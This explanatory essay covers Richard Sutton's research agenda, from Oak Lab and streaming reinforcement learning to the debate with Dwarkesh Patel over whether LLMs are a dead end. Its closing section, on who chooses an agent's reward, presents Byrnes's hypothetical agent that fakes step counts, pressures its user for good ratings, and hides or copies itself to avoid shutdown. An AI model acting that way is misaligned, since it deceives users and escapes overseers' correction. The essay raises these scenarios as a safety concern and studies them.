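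Oak Lab's first research post, in July 2026, presented NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks. The Next Web reported that in Sutton and Javed's tests it learned the real pattern in noisy data, while ordinary training fitted the noise. The news article gives no error rates or network sizes. Nicol Schraudolph had already extended IDBD to networks in 1999. Oak Lab has yet to show that its version works in large networks, over long periods, and without retuning θ for every problem.

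### Learning from each moment once

Reinforcement-learning programs usually store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random batches of it. This lets the network learn from each event many times, and averaging over a batch reduces the effect of unusual events. A streaming agent updates its weights after each step and then discards the data. It needs little memory, but a single unusual event can disrupt its learning.

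In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood called the usual failure of streaming agents the "stream barrier". Their remedy, Stream-X, is a group of algorithms that keep inputs and rewards on a steady scale and limit the size of each update. The algorithms also use eligibility traces, a fading record of the weights that contributed to recent predictions, so that a new error can correct earlier predictions too. Each algorithm used the same settings for all its tasks. One learned to play the video game Pong from pixels while running on a microcontroller, a small chip found in household appliances. The researchers also tried streaming learning on a physical robot, Open Ant, in a laboratory where conditions changed.

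Javed, Sutton and Arsalan Sharifnassab published SwiftTD in the same year. It combines learned step sizes with a limit on overshooting, and it improved temporal-difference predictions in Atari games, mainly with linear predictors.

Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from the other end. Ordinary training decides how far to move the weights and accepts whatever happens to the output. Sharifnassab and colleagues, who include Sutton, first decide how much the output should change and then calculate the step size that will produce about that change. For a value function, the basic rule is

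α = η / ‖g‖²

where α is the step size, η is the fraction of the error to remove, and g is the gradient, the list of numbers that says how strongly the prediction responds to each weight. The expression ‖g‖² is the sum of their squares.

Suppose a value function has one weight, the temporal-difference error is 2, and the agent wants to remove a tenth of it. The prediction should therefore rise by 0.2. A fixed step size of 0.1 gives very different results depending on how sensitive the prediction is:

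| Change in prediction per unit of weight | Result with a fixed step size of 0.1 | Step size under the new rule | Result under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +3.2 | 0.00625 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

In the first row, the fixed step size overshoots the error of 2, and in the second it barely changes the prediction. The researchers apply the same principle to the policy by controlling how much each update changes the log-probability of the action the agent just took.

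The calculation is only approximate because a network isn't linear, but it was close. In three simulated robot tasks, with eligibility traces switched off, the actual change in the value prediction was between 0.88 and 1.07 times the intended change in about 98% of updates.

The researchers compared their agent with StreamAC, the Stream-X algorithm for these tasks, over 30 independent runs. They also removed a component that rescales rewards, to see how much each method relied on it. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

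| Simulated robot | New method | StreamAC | New method without reward scaling | StreamAC without reward scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,513 | 4,898 | 5,423 | 558 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,064 | 4,830 | 3,986 | 573 |
| Hopper | 2,254 | 2,113 | 2,094 | 295 |
| Humanoid | 6,227 | 4,920 | 5,534 | 1,011 |

With every component in place, the new method was clearly better on Ant and Humanoid, but the differences on HalfCheetah and Hopper were small compared with the uncertainty in the averages. Its larger advantage was that it kept working without reward scaling. It still depended on other components, such as normalised inputs, without which its score on Humanoid fell to 718.

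The method also uses far less computation than SAC, a standard algorithm with a replay buffer. One SAC update takes more than 100 times as many arithmetic operations as one update of the streaming agent, which ran on a single ordinary processor. In several tasks, the new method closed most of the performance gap to algorithms with a replay buffer. Amii (2026) lists the paper as accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

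This is good evidence that an agent can learn without storing data, at least in simulated robots and video games. It isn't an independent replication of Stream-X, because Elsayed and Mahmood co-wrote both papers. It also doesn't show that the agent remembers what it has learned. The new rule controls the prediction for the current state, but the same weights produce the predictions for every other state. Sharifnassab and colleagues warn that a large step can cause big unintended changes to those other predictions. The safeguard they tried didn't help in their benchmarks, and they suggest also adding learned step sizes.

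### Oak Lab's target

Sutton and Javed announced Toronto-based Oak Lab on 13 July 2026. The Decoder reports that the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters (the numbers a network learns, mostly its weights) that needs only 20 watts to learn and plan in real time. The company says its algorithms save computation and energy by learning without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026).

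The largest network in the experiments above is probably the 18-layer one that learned CIFAR-100. A standard network of that design has about 11 million parameters, so Oak Lab's target is roughly 90,000 times as large. The CIFAR-100 network also trained on stored images, going through them many times, and it did not act or plan.

Javed told Sequoia Capital that the goal is impossible with current technology, because keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. In support, Sutton calculated that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 20 watts then would need 2,000 watts today. Over five years, the same rate gives only a tenfold improvement, so the agent would have to run on 200 watts today. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already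 do better than 2,000 watts, but he didn't point to a system that does.

Sutton and Javed haven't published a complete OaK agent. In the same episode, Sutton described implementing the architecture as what the company will do "if everything goes right". Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, because a new kind of algorithm won't match the best existing systems at first. He thinks the big AI companies are too committed to their products to accept such a setback.

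## Are large language models a dead end, or a starting point for learning from experience?

Sutton has given two different answers to this question. In an April 2025 paper with David Silver, he counted some systems built on LLMs as early cases of learning from experience. Five months later, he told Patel that LLMs were "exactly starting in the wrong place".

### From human data to experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divide the recent history of AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, agents learned by reinforcement learning in games such as backgammon, Go and StarCraft, where the reward was exact and they could easily practise many times. They beat the best human players but never progressed from these closed problems to open-ended ones. The era of human data brought LLMs, which can do far more kinds of task but, unlike the earlier agents, cannot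 discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton think developers have nearly used up the text that could still improve a strong model. In the era of experience, agents will generate their own data by acting, and that data will improve as the agents improve.

The paper illustrates the four changes it describes with the example of a health assistant. A chatbot usually carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, whereas the assistant would follow one user for months or years. It would read data from the user's wearable devices as well as what the user types. Its reward would come from measurements such as resting heart rate, and no expert would have to approve its advice. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, it would use a transition model to predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. It wouldn't have to reason in human language, since Silver and Sutton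 think more efficient ways of thinking exist.

People can still supply the reward. Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded when it is based on the consequences of an agent's action. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the recipe by reading it is guessing how the cake will turn out. With grounded rewards, an agent can discover a good recipe that the expert would have rejected.

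Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a formal proving system. People supplied only about one proof in a thousand, but theirs came first, and Sutton later told Patel that starting with human knowledge and then learning from experience had always turned out badly.

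Silver and Sutton also mention a DeepSeek model that learned to reason by being rewarded for solving problems, and agents that operate a computer through the same interface a person uses. They write that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already "a sufficiently powerful foundation". According to the blog article *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised a seed round of about $1 billion.

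### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton's basic complaint in the interview was that an LLM predicts what a person would say, whereas a model of the world predicts what will happen. Patel answered that you can ask an LLM how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed that it would answer well but didn't count the answer as a real prediction, because the LLM wouldn't change if the user did something else.

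The complaint that LLMs predict what people would say, rather than what will happen, is the weaker half of this argument. People write down what happens, so a network that learns to continue laboratory reports has to predict the results of experiments as well as their wording. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel grants that developers don't specifically train LLMs to model the effects of their own actions. But he thinks that people who conclude from this that LLMs have no world model are defining the term by how a system learned rather than by what it can do.

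Sutton is right that a large language model's weights don't change when something unexpected happens. But his claim that these models don't adjust to surprises is less convincing within a single conversation, since a model working on a maths problem may respond to a failed approach by trying another.

Part of the disagreement arises because an LLM's single output serves as both a prediction and an action. Steven Byrnes, who works on making reinforcement-learning agents safe, describes this oddity in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). In pretraining, seeing that the next letter is "a" makes the network output "a" itself, whereas a person can guess the next word of someone else's sentence without saying it. Patel can therefore call an LLM's output a prediction about what comes next, while Sutton calls it a choice of what to say.

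Silver and Sutton also worry that an agent that learns to reason by imitating people may inherit their mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Patel makes a similar argument on Sutton's behalf, imagining an LLM trained only on texts written before 1900, which would probably fail to come up with relativity. Both examples assume a model that can't run experiments, but an LLM agent with access to a laboratory could.

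### Is there a right thing to say?

Sutton follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) isn't a goal in his sense, because it doesn't change the world. He argues that without a goal, nothing makes one answer better than another. So he also denies that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge, since prior knowledge has to be a first guess at a truth the agent can later check.

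Patel replied that a model that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepted that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He had also said that people can give a reinforcement learning agent prior knowledge, which the agent then checks against reward. Together, these points imply that an LLM's pretraining counts as prior knowledge once developers reward the model for correct proofs.

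Such knowledge can make rewards frequent enough to learn from. Suppose a proof takes 20 correct steps and the agent gets a reward only at the end. An agent that picks the right step one time in ten will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward. If pretraining raises the chance to 80% per step, the agent succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can begin. Patel makes the same point without numbers, arguing that nobody knows how to train a model from scratch by reward alone to solve olympiad problems or write whole applications.

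### Squirrels, babies and zebras

Sutton also argues from how animals learn. He told Patel that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation", and that babies learn by waving their hands and moving their eyes to see what happens. He sees schooling as a late exception, unique to humans. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

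Research on newborn imitation has moved in Sutton's favour. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies two to three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out his tongue. But in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported that they had followed 106 infants through their first nine weeks and found no good evidence of copying. Sutton's claim goes too far, however, when applied to all animals. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until its own song matches. Even so, the bird has only a target sound and must find the muscle movements by trial and error, much as Sutton says babies do when learning to speak.

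Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. Young hunters have to copy their elders, and knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton agreed with this account but called it a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning. That seems to understate an ability that, as Patel pointed out, let people build semiconductors.

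Byrnes's explanation of human imitation fits Sutton's theory better than it fits LLMs. People copy others because they want to, and they're more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it than if someone they despise does. The desire to copy comes from past rewards, whereas a pretrained LLM copies text without any such motive.

Karpathy concedes that supervised learning is almost absent in animals, but he denies that animals start from nothing. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), he points out that a zebra can walk as soon as it's born, so evolution must have encoded much of its ability in DNA. Since nobody is going to re-run evolution, Karpathy describes pretraining in *Animals vs Ghosts* as "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from scratch before reinforcement learning begins.

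This is a good answer to the argument from nature because it explains why a machine might need a stage of learning that squirrels don't go through. Sutton also likes the idea of a head start. He told Patel that a digital agent could learn about the world once and then be copied, which he expects to save far more effort than learning from people. But copying wouldn't help the first agent, which would have no predecessor.

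### When several rules fit the same examples

Gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce its error. Sutton also argues that this method finds a solution to the problems the network was trained on, but that nothing in it favours a solution that will work on new ones.

Suppose a program has one example, in which the input 2 gives the output 4. Doubling fits this and so does squaring, but for an input of 3 they give 6 and 9. Let the program predict

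a·x + b·x²

and start with both weights, a and b, at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the quantity it multiplies. Here x is 2 and x² is 4, so b always grows twice as fast as a. The program stops at a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, which gives the correct 4 for the example and 8.4 for an input of 3.

So gradient descent prefers some solutions to others, but its preference depends on the size of the inputs and here matches neither rule. Sutton is right that good generalisation isn't guaranteed, but how well large networks generalise in practice is a separate question. Patel gave the example of coding agents, which have become better at choosing, from the many ways to write a library, designs that programmers like. Sutton credited researchers, who keep adjusting a system until it generalises well. He also said LLMs have been trained on so much text that nobody can tell which problems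 are new to them.

### Discovery and mathematics

By 2026, Sutton had made his objection more precise. In his speech "AI Creativity and Discovery", he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system produces different options, tests them and keeps what works. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026), he thinks a purely generative model produces variation but can't evaluate which of its new ideas are good, so good ideas are lost if nobody recognises them.

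The evaluation can come from a person who picks the best of several images, or from a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs. Sutton therefore credited AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with "true creativity and true discovery". His criticism now applies to models that don't evaluate their output while they run. This position is much closer to the paper with Silver than to the interview, and it allows an LLM to be the part of a system that proposes ideas.

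Mathematics is a good test of the claim that LLMs can only repeat what people know. As Patel stresses in his later reflections, the models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad were solving problems they hadn't seen. Sutton's doubt about whether a model has already seen the problems it solves therefore doesn't apply to them in its simple form. AlphaProof had solved new problems a year earlier, after starting from human proofs.

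These results count against "dead end" if the phrase means that a system that starts from human work can only reproduce it. They fit the 2026 speech much better, since mathematics has unusually clear tests of success. But while AlphaProof used a formal proving system to check its work, the gold-medal models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so they seem to have evaluated at least some of their work through informal mathematical reasoning.

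Sutton, however, told Patel that mathematics is different. Working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is like standard planning, he said, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. A gold medal at the Olympiad doesn't show that an LLM agent could learn how a particular factory works. The Decoder also considers it an open question how far these systems can go beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

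### Learning on the job

Retention is the part of discovery that LLMs handle worst. Mathematicians can build on a new proof that an LLM finds, but finding the proof doesn't change the model's weights. Patel, who agrees with Sutton here, notes that most of the computation spent on an LLM goes into running it for users, and that the model learns nothing lasting from this use. In a post quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he calls the problem "a huge bottleneck" and blames it for companies' difficulty in getting humanlike work out of LLMs.

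A system built on an LLM might learn from experience by keeping the model's weights fixed and storing the lessons elsewhere. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a whole system can learn continually even if the LLM inside it doesn't change. An agent might write "this client wants prices in euros" in a file and read the file before each job. A footnote in Silver and Sutton's paper allows for something similar, saying that an agent may adapt by changing its weights or through feedback in its context. But in his interview with Patel, Sutton said that what a continual learner finds out "just goes into the weights".

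Notes work well for facts that fit in a sentence. They're less promising for skills that people may have but be unable to describe, such as a mechanic's ability to tell from the sound of a machine that a bearing is about to fail. As the file of notes grows, it also leaves less room in the context for the task.

The other route is to update the weights. Patel says that, according to researchers he knows, the simplest method, training an LLM on everything it observes, doesn't work very well. He suggests letting the model decide when to train itself and rewarding it if the training helps with later problems, though he doesn't know whether this would work.

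Reinforcement learning as developers now use it is also a slow way to learn a job. Patel points out that a right-or-wrong result gives the model about one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, after an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. At the success rate of one in 87 in the example above, the average is about 0.09 bits. Sutton answers that an agent should learn mainly by using everything it observes to correct its transition model, and only partly from reward.

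AI companies' spending offers some indirect evidence that they weren't counting on a humanlike learner soon. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that this approach would be doomed if a humanlike learner were close, presumably because such a learner could pick up Excel at work. But the companies may also have wanted products that were useful on the first day.

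The evidence favours Sutton's diagnosis more than his conclusion. LLM agents can carry facts from one job to the next, but none of the agents in these examples steadily gains skill from its own work the way a new employee does. That is a gap in LLMs as developers now build and use them, but it doesn't show that a better learner has to start without an LLM. Patel expects LLMs to reach general AI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas. Sutton has become less dismissive of LLMs, and said in the Sequoia Capital episode that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

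### Who decides what the agent wants?

An agent that learns from grounded rewards needs someone to choose them. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines measurements into a single reward according to the user's goal. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to maximise this reward. The user then says how satisfied she is, and her feedback is used to adjust the combination so that the reward better matches her satisfaction.

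Suppose the reward is the day's steps in thousands plus the hours of sleep. A plan with 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 25, and a gentler plan with 10,000 steps and 8 hours scores 18, so the agent recommends the first. When the user complains of exhaustion, the network halves the weight on steps and doubles the weight on sleep. The plans now score 20 and 21, so the agent switches to the gentler one. Silver and Sutton hope that such corrections would stop an agent from covering the Earth in paperclip factories, but they add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

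Byrnes thinks the proposal fails for any sufficiently capable agent. The agent could take the user's step counter and attach it to a paint shaker. With 50,000 false steps and 8 hours of sleep, this plan would score 41 under the corrected reward, more than either honest plan. The user's feedback would not prevent this, because the agent could also pressure her into giving good ratings. Byrnes argues that every reward in the proposed family has some such flaw, so even a clever method of choosing among them would select a bad one.

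Today developers deal with such failures by switching the agent off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work for years and then stop working. A person who plans well packs a lunch if the cafeteria may be closed, and an agent that plans equally well would prepare for the possibility of its programmers switching it off. It might hide what it was doing or copy itself elsewhere. The agent also chooses plans using its value function, which can be wrong about unfamiliar situations, and correcting it after it has escaped would be too late.

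Byrnes raises an objection that bears on whether to start from LLMs. He agrees with Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be reinforcement-learning agents. But he thinks the kindness of today's LLMs is mostly genuine, because they take their behaviour from human text, and that an agent which learned only from measured rewards would not inherit this kindness. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that AI which moves away from human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret.

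A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that developers will have to solve the problem anyway, since an agent that fakes its results isn't useful. Byrnes answered that an owner could withhold the reward until the money was in the bank. The agent would then do profitable work without caring about the owner, until it could seize the reward itself. This shows that commercial success needn't require a solution, but Byrnes's claim that every reward in the family is dangerous rests on examples, not a proof. The optimist in his 2026 dialogue *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objects that he can't just declare ruthlessness the default. Byrnes does think a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody has found one.

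Silver said in a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes, that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. When Patel suggested giving AI good values as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. He thinks succession to AI or to AI-enhanced humans is inevitable, because no authority can stop it and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He encourages people to take pride in it.
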